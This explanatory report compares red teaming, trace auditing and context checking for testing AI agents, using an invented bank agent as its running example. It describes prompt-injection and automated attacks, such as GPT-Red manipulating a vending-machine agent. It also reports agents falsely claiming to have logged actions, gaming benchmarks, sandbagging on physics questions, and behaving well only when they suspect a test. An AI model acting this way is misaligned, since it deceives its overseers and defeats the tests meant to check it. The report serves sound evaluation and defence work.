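Being able to test attacks on the target seems to explain a good part of the automated attackers' advantage. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5, which has no special training in attack. It did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did better still. Human red teamers also revise their drafts, but fatigue and hourly pay limit how much they can do.

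In both studies, people had already done some of the red teamer's work by setting where the attack would go in each scenario and what harm it should aim for. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

OpenAI's live test goes somewhat further. GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office, using a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is much closer to what a human red team does for a client, but people still chose the target and the three objectives, and supplied the simulation.

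The evidence that automated attackers find new strategies is weaker. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a novel class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. But a strategy of the same name ranks first in Dziemian and colleagues' list of what worked for human attackers in late 2025. GPT-Red may well have found it independently, but human attackers had found it too. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy among the successful attacks from their search.

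On current evidence, a trained program will probably write a better attack than most people would, once someone has specified where an attacker can write and what harm to look for. Neither study measured whether the program can also work out where to look in a business it has little information about.

A team that can afford both human and automated attackers can combine their results. *Render Before Reading* does this, counting a case as broken if any attacker of either kind breaks it. Its seven professionals worked 144 hours for about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. That is roughly $52 per successful strategy, a small price if one of them would have let an attacker empty an account. The pooled score still depends on coverage. The professionals tried 42 of the 45 cases, and the other three count as zero for them.

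### Why attack success rates rarely compare

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. It depends as much on how the tester counts as on the agent. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its automated system achieved a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout in three hours. In the late-2025 competition, the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 8.5%. These figures don't show that Llama Scout is ten times easier to attack, because the two exercises had different attackers, goals and rules.

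The number of attempts makes the largest difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose an attack on the bank's agent has a 2% chance of working each time it is tried. The chance that it works at least once in 25 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Over 100 attempts, it is about 87%. Two testers could therefore report success rates of 2% and 87% for the same attack on the same agent, if one counts single attempts and the other counts sets of 100.

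Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this flaw in a published study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. The study reported 89% success for a new method, which had 392 chances at each request, and 31% for an older one, which was judged on a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a Llama 2 model 160 requests from a different study without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each at a setting that made the answers vary widely. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% on the same model.

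The formula can also mislead, because attempts are seldom independent. In the late-2025 competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. An even spread over the 37 scenarios that counted would be about 324 attempts each, and independent attempts at that success rate would have broken roughly 80% of the scenarios. Participants broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. They didn't spread their effort evenly, and some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

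An average can hide the same thing at the bank. If one scenario in fifty always fails and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 2%, and after 25 attempts at each scenario, still only 2% of scenarios will have failed. The bank should therefore apply the formula to each scenario separately.

Definitions of success differ too. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues counted a success only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% of attempts met both conditions. The denominator can also change within a single exercise. In the spring competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published overall rate is 12.7%, apparently because it counts user sessions, each of which could contain many attempts.

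| Exercise | Attacker | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people | Successes per user session | 12.7% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people | Successes per attempt, usually including concealment | 0.5–8.5%, by model |
| Nasr and colleagues | A crowd of people | Scenarios that anyone broke | 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues | One automated search | Scenarios broken within 800 queries | 69% |
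| OpenAI | GPT-Red | Scenarios with a successful attack | 84% |

The scorer can distort a comparison even when everything else matches. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge tends towards false alarms on one system and missed failures on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%.

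Testers can make sound comparisons by holding these things fixed. *GreyZone* (2026) tests four automated red-teaming services, including PyRIT, on the same 46 scenarios in existing agent applications, and judges success by checking what happened in the application. The bank can do something similar on a small scale by testing each new version of its agent with the same scenarios, number of attempts and judge.

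### Whether red teaming is too occasional and too loose

Bousetouane's complaint that human red teaming is occasional and leaves nothing behind has become less true of the large competitions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's contest on planted instructions has run six times since late 2025, including every month from June to August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned repeated rounds, each with new scenarios and current models, because fixed tests go out of date quickly.

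The complaint still holds for a single company. People in the competitions attack models in workplaces the organisers invented, so they won't find the bank's two refund limits. Hiring a team like the one in *Render Before Reading* for every monthly release would cost the bank about $240,000 a year. One such exercise costs as much as 4,000 of the longer ProofAgent runs at $5 each. In practice the bank would bring in people once or twice a year, or after a major change, and rely on saved attacks in between.

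However, saved attacks lose their value. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the late-2025 competition on GPT-5.6, the only apparent success was a marking error. GPT-5.6 may be that robust, but a test that nothing fails can no longer be used to tell a good version from a slightly worse one. A clean score on old attacks can also be misleading. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using methods that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

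A trained attacker doesn't fully avoid this problem, because developers also use it to train the defender. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks now succeed against it. On tests that OpenAI kept out of the training, including GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole field of coding tasks, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but the gap is a good reason to use an attacker that the developer didn't train against.

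Red teaming is also unstandardised. Across 228 exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions varied in 13 respects, including length, the expertise of the attackers and whether anyone had defined harm. Two teams could test the same system for the same danger in almost entirely different ways. Feffer and colleagues propose publishing the instructions along with the results. Complete standardisation would defeat the purpose, since a red team that follows a fixed script does the same job as a harness, but more slowly and at greater cost.

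Many red teams don't set out to measure anything, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt them from their criticism because such an exercise serves as an "existence proof". If a red teamer gets another customer's card number out of the bank's agent, the bank has a fault to fix, however many attempts it took. Comparability becomes a problem when the findings are used as a measurement, as when a manager asks whether this year's seven findings are better than last year's nine.

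Majumdar and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which applies to both automated and human attackers. They argue that most AI red teaming examines the model and neglects the system around it: the software, the data, the staff, and the decisions made before anyone wrote code. They want red teams involved at every stage, from the first proposal to retirement, and asking, among other things, whether the problem needs AI at all. Even if the bank's model were perfectly robust, such a team would still need to ask who can edit the refund policy, what the agent does when the logging system is down, and whether staff check a refund that the agent describes as approved.

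The position paper by Majumdar and colleagues has no experiments, but its argument fits the results of Puppala and colleagues, who got very different break rates from one model in different agent frameworks. The Gray Swan competitions only partly answer the objection, because their agents use simulated tools and serve no real customers. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that much of what is now called red teaming could be structured and automated, which would leave people free for the work that takes judgement.

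### What a red team would find in the bank's agent

A red team is most useful for finding fault 4, the instruction hidden in a customer's document. A person who knows how documents reach the agent can try forms of the instruction that no trap contains. An automated attacker like GPT-Red might do this faster, but only after someone has realised that customers' documents can be used to attack the agent and has given GPT-Red a document to write in.

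A red team should also find fault 3, the card details inside a story, if the rules allow long conversations. The late-2025 competition allowed only single-turn attacks, so nobody could have found it there.

A red teamer who can read the agent's instructions will see that the two refund limits in Fault 1 conflict and request a $180 refund. Without that access, a red teamer would find the fault only by chance, as the harness would.

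Whether red teamers catch fault 2, the false claim of a logged call, also depends on their access. They will catch it if they can see the tool calls, but paying an expert to do this is wasteful when the harness's fixed rule does it for almost nothing.

Fault 5, in which the agent skips identity checks when nothing suggests a test, is hard for both people and harnesses to find because an attack looks like a test. The person most likely to catch it is a red teamer who behaves like an ordinary customer, makes a routine request, gives the wrong date of birth and sees whether the agent notices. Competitions pay people to break things, so few participants would think to try this.

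## The case for auditing traces and tying findings to evidence

Suppose a red teamer gives the bank's agent the wrong date of birth, and the agent replies that it can't help with the account. The agent may have checked the date and rejected it, or it may have accessed the account without checking anything and then hit a technical error. The reply is the same either way, so the red teamer has to read the tool calls to know whether the agent passed.

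People who favour auditing traces think most test scores mean little until somebody has established what the agent did, whether it passed or failed. For example, when a customer is genuine, an agent that checks identity and an agent that skips the check both refund the right person. A test that looks only at the final state of the accounts will pass both.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the most detail in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A company that deploys an agent because of its test score assumes that the score reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent did nothing dangerous during the test. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the score. A coding agent can pass by copying a fix from the project's history, and a capable agent can fail because its tools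 don't work. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a branch of the code.

Kirgis's co-authors include people from the UK AI Security Institute, Meridian Labs, Transluce and Apollo Research, all of which build software for reading traces, so they aren't neutral. But much of their evidence comes from specific cases where reading the traces changed a result.

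### Benchmark results that traces overturned

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then searched the traces from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. A Docent user describes a behaviour in words, and language models look for it across thousands of traces.

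On a web research benchmark, the search turned up eight cases in which agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The worst discovery was that the official code for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, included an agent whose prompt contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues learned this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded that agent's results.

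Kirgis and colleagues later examined the airline tasks in the same benchmark and found errors that lowered scores. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, particularly those on which more capable agents did worse. Judge models then read the traces and assessed whether the benchmark should have accepted the agent's work, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading.

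The benchmark's score is the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. Across 13 models, removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average nearly doubled because Kirgis and colleagues removed half the tasks, and the agents had almost never passed those. An average of 20.8% on the original 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40% of the remaining 25 is 10. Removing the tasks is right if they are faulty, and Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same errors. But a search that starts from failed tasks is less likely to find tasks where the benchmark accepts bad work, so 40% may be somewhat too high.

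The traces also revealed a difference between two agents with similar scores. When customers pressed for an exception to the rules, the agent built on GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as the one built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bank would want to know this before choosing between them.

Other organisations report similar corrections. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one benchmark by 16%, and an overly strict grader that understated Claude Opus 4.5's result on another by 17%. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, describes using automated trace analysis to find and fix cheating in the centre's own evaluations.

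Fixing badly made benchmarks probably won't remove the need to read traces. Kirgis and colleagues agree that a perfect benchmark would make trace reading less necessary, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The cases above support them, since several of the faults were in well-known benchmarks and people found them only by reading the traces.

### What a trace has to record

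An auditor can check only what the software recorded. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, say each step of a trace should contain the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what came back from the environment. Kirgis and colleagues would also have the record start with the task, the instructions and the tool settings, and end with the agent's final answer, the grader's criteria and the grader's decision. The starting material can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider may each add their own instructions.

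The bank's auditor needs both each tool call and its result. If the agent uses the logging tool but the tool returns an error, the agent's statement that it has logged the call is still false.

The auditor also has to know whether the record is complete. Bousetouane's documentation for ProofAgent Harness includes a sample wrapper for agents built with common frameworks. The wrapper passes on the agent's list of tool calls, or an empty list if the framework supplies none. An auditor who received an empty list couldn't tell whether the agent had called no tools or its calls hadn't been recorded. A rule that compared claims with recorded calls would then flag all of an honest agent's reported actions as fabricated. To prevent this, the developer can make the wrapper report an error when the list is missing.

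### Rules, judge models and readers

An audit can use rules, a judge model or a human reader. A rule-based check is a program that tests the trace for something definite, such as whether the agent called a required tool. It takes very little compute and gives the same verdict every time, but it finds only what its author thought to test. A judge model can look for behaviour that is hard to write a rule for, such as misleading a customer, but it makes mistakes. A human reader is slow but can notice a fault that nobody has described yet.

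The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* combines all three. Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that the institute built with Meridian Labs. Users write "scanners", functions that take part of a trace and return a result. Scout can run them on thousands of traces at once. Its ready-made scanners look for refusals, attempts to call tools that don't exist, and signs that the model may have detected a test.

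The institute recommends reading some traces before writing a scanner. Under its approach, people start with a broad question, collect traces, read a few, and then narrow the question to something a scanner can detect. After the first run, they compare a sample of the scanner's results with human labels. One person can label something objective, such as whether code runs, but the institute advises using several people for questions such as whether an output was harmful.

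The accuracy a scanner needs depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for agents that delete databases. Such deletions are rare, so a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms, and the scanner should be designed to miss as few cases as possible. If the auditor instead wants to estimate how a behaviour affects an agent's success, both false alarms and misses can bias the estimate.

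Developers often read traces when something has gone wrong, but Huo and colleagues point out that they rarely turn what they find into a reusable test. The tools that display traces are usually separate from those that run tests. A developer can therefore find a fault, fix it, and get no warning when a later version reintroduces it.

### Two rules for tool calls

The false claims and missing calls described earlier in the report each suggest a rule. The first looks for an action that the agent claims to have taken without making a matching call:

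```
for each turn in the trace:
    for each action the reply claims is done:
        if no successful call so far performs that action:
            report "claimed action, no matching call"
```

The second looks for a required call that is missing:

```
for each turn in the trace:
    if the turn meets the rule's condition:
        if the required call does not follow in time:
            report "required call missing"
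```

Bousetouane's June 2026 study applied checks of this kind to agents for code generation, financial advice and medical triage. The agents ran on four commercial models, and the harness ran on one of five open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The 47 configurations produced 23,500 turns. Bousetouane selected the configurations instead of testing every combination, so most pairings of agent and harness model appear only once in each domain.

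The code-writing agent with the false claims and the financial adviser with the missing calls both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The code-writing agent falsely claimed, among other things, that it had logged something or updated a working note. The adviser made ten logging calls for 40 turns of substantive discussion, so at least 30 of those turns had none. Agents on this model had the study's highest median score for following instructions, 8.6 out of 10, so a bank that looked only at the scores could easily have missed the problem.

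Bousetouane calls such findings objective and argues that they don't depend on the size of the harness model once the trace is available. This is true of comparing claims with calls, but something still has to decide which sentences are claims. Bousetouane quotes "I'll verify" as a false claim, but it is a promise that the agent might have kept on the next turn. A simple word search would miss "the call is now on your file", which claims an action without using the verb "log".

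The rule for missing calls needs a similar judgement about which turns count as substantive. The finding would survive a stricter count, because even if only 25 turns were substantive, at least 15 would still lack a call. It depends more on how one reads the rule. The agent had to log "after substantive financial discussion", which Bousetouane takes to mean after every such turn. If one entry could cover several turns, the agent's ten calls might have been enough.

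The study also gives only limited support to the claim that small models can do this work. In the two runs behind these findings, the harness used its two largest models, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. The Bousetouane paper from May describes a 4-billion-parameter model catching the medical agent's false claim of an escalation, but the June study doesn't report how many such faults models of each size found or missed.

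The bank can avoid most of these difficulties by writing rules about events instead of language. Its agent must log every call, so each session should contain a successful use of the logging tool. If the agent checks identity with a tool, it must do so before using any tool that opens an account. A program can check both rules without interpreting language.

### A finding that a reader can check

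An auditor who finds a fault has to convince the person who will fix it. In an evidence-linked report, each finding points to the part of the trace that supports it. A finding about the bank's agent might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 14 | Find the passage and read what came before it |
| Quotation | "I've logged this call for you." | See the exact words behind the finding |
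| Rule or metric | Claimed action, no matching call | Check the finding against the standard |
| Severity | High | Decide how soon to fix it |
| Dissent | One judge read the sentence as a promise | See that the finding involves interpretation |
| Agent version | Instructions and tools of 3 March | Reproduce the fault and test the fix |

When a finding is that an agent did not take an action, the trace has no passage to quote as evidence. The report should state which turns the program searched and which tool names it looked for. A developer may have renamed the logging tool, in which case the search would miss calls the agent did make.

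The severity rating depends on who assigns it. ProofAgent's judges label every turn, and the line between a soft failure and a failure is hard to draw. In the Bousetouane example, the medical agent falsely claimed to have made an escalation. The harness recorded this as a soft failure and still scored the agent 7.4 overall, but a hospital with a patient waiting for a doctor would probably call it a failure.

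Labelling every turn makes the audit easier to inspect, since a reader can see that a judge passed turn 31 rather than skipped it. But three judges applying five metrics to 50 turns produce 750 labels, and few people will read them all. The labels also don't show when a judge has overlooked a leak, because it passes that turn as it would a harmless one.

The link therefore points the reader to a passage, but it doesn't show that the judge read the passage correctly or found every case. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the traces Docent had flagged, which helps estimate how many of the flagged cases are real. To estimate how many cases Docent missed, someone also has to check some unflagged traces.

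Keeping the trace lets a stronger judge model or a human expert reassess the same run if someone disputes a finding, so the bank doesn't have to repeat the conversation.

### Reading a run of 13 million tokens

One person can read a 50-turn conversation. Agents that work for days on a research project produce far more text, and they often delegate work to other agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for such runs. The UK AI Security Institute released the tool, which builds on Inspect Scout, in October.

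Transect puts everything in a run on one timeline, with a step for each output of the main agent. Some scanners extract facts already in the log, such as tool use, messages from people and the number of tokens. Others use a judge model to label what the agent was doing at each step, using categories the analyst defines in advance. A reader can follow any event or label back to the place in the trace it came from.

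Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the tool on an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had to answer a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper and write up the results as a finished manuscript. The main agent produced 580 outputs and launched sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read that much ordinary English prose.

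In the timeline, the agent first spent a long stretch sorting out permissions and tools, often with a human operator's help. It then moved between building tests and running them, and spent the last part of the run drafting and reviewing the paper. Drafting and self-review accounted for about three quarters of the tokens in the breakdown. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

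Each output could have only one main label, so the count of hypotheses would miss any that came up during other work. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat the low count as a reason to examine the run more closely, and as weak evidence that the agent did not form hypotheses.

Pilditch and colleagues also measured how stable the labels were by having the judge label each output five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs. They acknowledge that stable labels can still be wrong, and they had no human labels for comparison. The judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

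In a simpler check that needed much less interpretation, Transect searched public registries for the references in the agent's manuscript and could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human paper. This gives a reviewer 18 specific references to check, though a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference.

Trace analysis also leaves the analyst many choices, including the judge model, the categories, and whether to label single actions or longer stretches of work. Two careful analysts can choose differently and reach different conclusions about the same run. Transect saves the judge's instructions, inputs and answers, so another analyst can see how the judge produced the labels without paying to run it again.

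### What traces leave out

Even a detailed log can omit things the auditor needs. Pilditch and colleagues tried to reconstruct how the sub-agents had worked together by finding cases where one agent read a file that another had written. They found 922 cases but could assign a purpose to only 364. Their software didn't interpret some shell commands and direct messages, and the log lacked the contents of files as the agents had read them. An auditor who sees that an agent opened another agent's review can't tell from that alone whether it followed the advice.

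Recorded reasoning can reveal things that actions do not. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong, because it expected a penalty for doing too well. An auditor who saw only the wrong answers would have concluded that the model was bad at physics. However, a model's written reasoning need not describe what caused its action. An incriminating passage is a good reason to investigate, but one that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

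Long traces are difficult for software as well as people to review. Huo and colleagues note that a single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Some researchers reduce the material before anyone reads it. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, an ICML keynote, proposes that experts define what counts as success, and that scanners then select evidence for them to review. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a ledger that records each event as it happens and produces shorter summaries for different readers. Any selection can leave out the important passage, so the full trace has to remain available.

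Critics also object that using one language model to check another only moves the problem to the model doing the checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also argue that auditing traces costs less than running more tests, because the judge reads each trace only a few times. Their reply seems reasonable for a well-defined fault like a missing call, but less so for a vague one like poor judgement.

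A trace contains only what happened, and this is the most basic limit of auditing. Bousetouane argues that logs of real use underrepresent rare but serious risks. Suppose one customer in 10,000 tries to get card details out of the bank's agent with a fictional story. If the auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, the chance of finding at least one such attempt is about 10%. A rule can search every session, but finding a weakness that no customer has exploited requires someone to attack the agent.

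### Auditing the bank's sessions

The bank would gain most from auditing its real sessions, because these can expose fault 5, the skipped identity checks. The agent behaves properly whenever it suspects a test, so traces from a harness or a red team would look fine. If the agent uses a tool to check identity, the rule that this check must come before opening an account would catch every violation in live traces. If it only asks questions in the conversation, a judge or a person has to decide whether the answers were sufficient. Either way, the bank would learn of the fault after some accounts had been exposed. Real traces also contain customers' private data, so the bank would have to restrict who can read them.

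Fault 2, the false claim that a call was logged, is the easiest for an audit to find, as it was for the harness. The audit only has to check that every session contains a logging call, without interpreting anything the agent wrote.

An audit can find fault 3, the card details inside a story, only if a customer has told the agent such a story. A program can search the agent's replies for card numbers, which have a recognisable format, but it will miss a number the agent spells out in words.

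An auditor may notice the hidden instruction in fault 4 from its effects, such as a refund that the customer never requested. If the trace includes the text of the customer's document, the auditor can then find the instruction and save it as a trap, but by then the attack has succeeded at least once.

The conflicting refund limits in fault 1 are easy to miss in a single session. A $180 refund exceeds the lower limit but passes a rule based on the $250 limit. An auditor who compares several sessions may notice that the agent approves a $180 refund for one customer and refuses it for another, which is a good reason to read the agent's instructions.

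## The case for checking the context before the agent runs

The bank could have found its two refund limits by reading the instructions before the agent served anyone. People who favour context checks argue that many failures start with a defect like this one, which is visible in the instructions, tool descriptions or reference material before any conversation takes place.

Such a defect can stay hidden for a long time once the agent is running. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents. One passage in the prompt for Anthropic's Claude Code required the agent to always use a task-list tool, but the passages on committing code and opening pull requests forbade it. A model given both instructions follows one of them and continues without showing an error message. Mason argues that the ability to smooth over a contradiction also stops the running agent from noticing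 it, so something other than that agent has to check for it.

Bousetouane adds that a team often can't retrain the model but can rewrite its instructions. A check is also cheap. In Bousetouane's experiments, a 25-turn adversarial run used 1.0 to 1.1 million tokens, while the context added only about 400 to 1,000 tokens to each call. Bousetouane doesn't report the cost of the check, but having a few judges read a page or two of text must cost far less than the run. Mason spent $0.27 on model calls to analyse three prompts of 245 to 1,490 lines, not counting one pass that a subscription covered.

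Programmers have long used static analysis, which looks for faults in a program without running it. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes checking an agent's prompts, tool schemas, policies and memory settings in the same way. For example, a checker could test whether a prompt specifies which instructions the agent should trust and when it should ask for clarification.

### Seven criteria and one score

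Bousetouane built this kind of check into ProofAgent Harness. Judge models score the context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and give evidence for each score.

| Criterion | What the judges look for | Invented defect in the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role clarity | An explicit role, scope and goal | The instructions never state whether the agent may advise on loans |
| Guardrail coverage | Rules for refusing, escalating and protecting private data | No rule covers card details inside a story |
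| Instruction consistency | No conflicts, or an order of priority that settles them | One passage sets the refund limit at $100 and another at $250 |
| Tool schema quality | Clear names, inputs, side effects and error behaviour, and guidance on when to use each tool | The logging tool's description omits what the tool returns when it fails |
| Grounding sufficiency | Enough reliable material for the claims the agent has to make | The agent has to explain overdraft fees but has no list of fees |
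| Injection hardening | Separation of trusted instructions from untrusted text | Customers' documents arrive with no label marking them as untrusted |
| Token efficiency | No padding or needless repetition | The greeting script appears three times |

A prompt can be short without being token-efficient. A two-line prompt that omits the refund policy uses few tokens, but the agent will have to guess the policy.

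The overall score is a weighted average, where *q* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight:

*context score = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₇q₇) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₇)*

The weights are equal by default, though a team can change them to suit its work. The score then gets a grade of strong, adequate or weak. Bousetouane's paper leaves the two cut-offs between grades as symbols, so the grades mean little until somebody chooses values for the cut-offs.

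Like the behavioural score, this average can hide one bad result. If the bank's context scores 2 for instruction consistency because of the refund limits and 9 for everything else, the average is still 8.0, and doubling the weight on consistency lowers it only to 7.25. The bank would learn much more from the finding that quotes the two limits than from either average.

The harness keeps the context score out of both the behavioural score and the release decision. If the context score were part of the behavioural score, a better context would automatically raise it, and nobody could test whether better contexts lead to better behaviour, as Bousetouane has since tried to do. The bank also shouldn't reject an agent that behaves well because its instructions are untidy, or release one that leaks a card number because its instructions are tidy.

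### Whether a visible defect matters

A context check can suggest the cause of a failure and show where to aim the traps, but only a run can show whether the weakness matters. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often weaknesses in skills matter. Skills are packages of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads when it needs them. Human reviewers confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies across 575 skills, with at least one in about two thirds of the skills. Fan and colleagues then wrote 49 tasks, each designed to lead an agent into one inconsistency, and ran three models on them with the original skill and with a repaired one.

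The agents read the skill in 97% of the 441 paired runs, but the defect caused a failure in only 97 runs, or 22%. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, since these tasks were built to trigger the defects. The rate was 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most common cause, behind 41 of the 97 failures, was documentation that described something the code didn't do. When the documentation and the code contradicted each other, the agents recovered in 13 of 18 cases. Counting defects is therefore a poor way to estimate risk.

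Repairs raised every model's average score, but Haiku did worse on nine of the 49 tasks after the repair, and Qwen3.6-35B did worse on 14. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, because each model had only three tries at each version of a task. But Fan and colleagues warn that a small correction can push an agent onto a worse path, which is a good reason to test again after every fix.

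### One cycle on the refund limits

The bank's check flags the conflict and quotes both passages. The bank can then predict that the agent's decisions will vary for cases between the two limits and stay consistent for cases outside them.

To test this, the bank writes a trap in which a customer with a valid claim asks for $180. It adds requests for $80 and $300 for comparison, and runs each of the three 20 times. Suppose the agent approves the $180 refund in 13 runs and refuses it in seven, but handles the other amounts correctly every time. This is good evidence that the conflict is the cause, because the agent is inconsistent only where the limits disagree. If the agent had refused the $180 refund in all 20 runs, the conflict might be harmless for now, but it would still be worth removing because a new model could approve the refund.

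The check can't determine which limit is correct, so the person responsible for the bank's refund policy has to decide. If the correct limit is $100, the team deletes the other figure and states the limit in one place, so that nobody can later update one copy and forget the other. Having the refund tool reject anything above $100 would be safer still, since a limit in code doesn't depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

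The bank then repeats the three requests and runs its other traps, in case the correction broke something else. The agent should now refuse $180 every time. Twenty refusals in a row would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that still approved one request in ten would pass all 20 runs about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Since this fault costs the bank money, more runs are justified, and the bank should keep the trap for testing later versions.

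### What other context checkers have found

Mason's Arbiter looks for conflicts like the bank's. It divides a prompt into blocks and compares pairs of them using fixed rules. One such rule flags any tool that one block requires and another forbids. In Claude Code's prompt, which has 56 blocks, Mason identified 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, and 13 were rules repeated in several places with slightly different wording. Mason says a program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model.

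Arbiter also has language models read a prompt and note whatever seems interesting, which produced another 152 findings across the three agents. Nobody knows how many are false alarms. Mason originally reported that a person had reviewed them all, but withdrew the statement in October 2026 because there was no record of a verdict on each one.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a contradiction. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark for detecting conflicting instructions, gives the example of an email that must be both 150–200 words long and "brief". Its annotators rewrote such cases until the conflict was beyond dispute. A detector that does well on the benchmark may therefore do worse on real instructions, which still include vague cases.

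A checker can compare a tool's description with its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An agent chooses an MCP tool by its description and can't see the code. In one example, the tool is described as giving a weather forecast, but its code looks up exchange rates. The checker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had descriptions.

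The judge model's results depended heavily on how the question was phrased. When Shi and colleagues asked it whether a tool's description was consistent with the code, it caught only 47% of the real mismatches in a sample of 400 tools. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The finished checker uses both questions and has the model settle any disagreement between the answers. It caught 97% of the mismatches, and eight of the 200 flagged tools in the sample were false alarms.

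The 97% catch rate is probably higher than the checker would achieve in everyday use, because the checker had flagged half the tools in the sample but only 11% of the full set. Reviewers found five missed mismatches among 200 unflagged tools. At the same rate, the 15,123 unflagged tools in the full set would contain about 380, and the catch rate would fall to roughly 83%. That is still much better than the best general security scanner Shi and colleagues tried, which caught 50 of the sample's 197 mismatches, though it was designed to find other problems.

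Poor descriptions matter even when nobody means any harm. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that supply these tools, and found repeated tool names on 73% of them and wrong explanations of inputs on 3,449. When several servers did the same job, models chose the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. An attacker can write a good description too, so the bank shouldn't take clear wording as evidence that a tool is trustworthy.

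Scanners for malicious add-ons face a harder trade-off between misses and false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner in its default setting caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Adding a language model to it made both figures worse, with 68 caught and 40 false alarms. The paper's own system also caught 68, but with only five false alarms. Most of its improvement came from trying each skill in a sandbox, so the most accurate system in this comparison did more than read the context.

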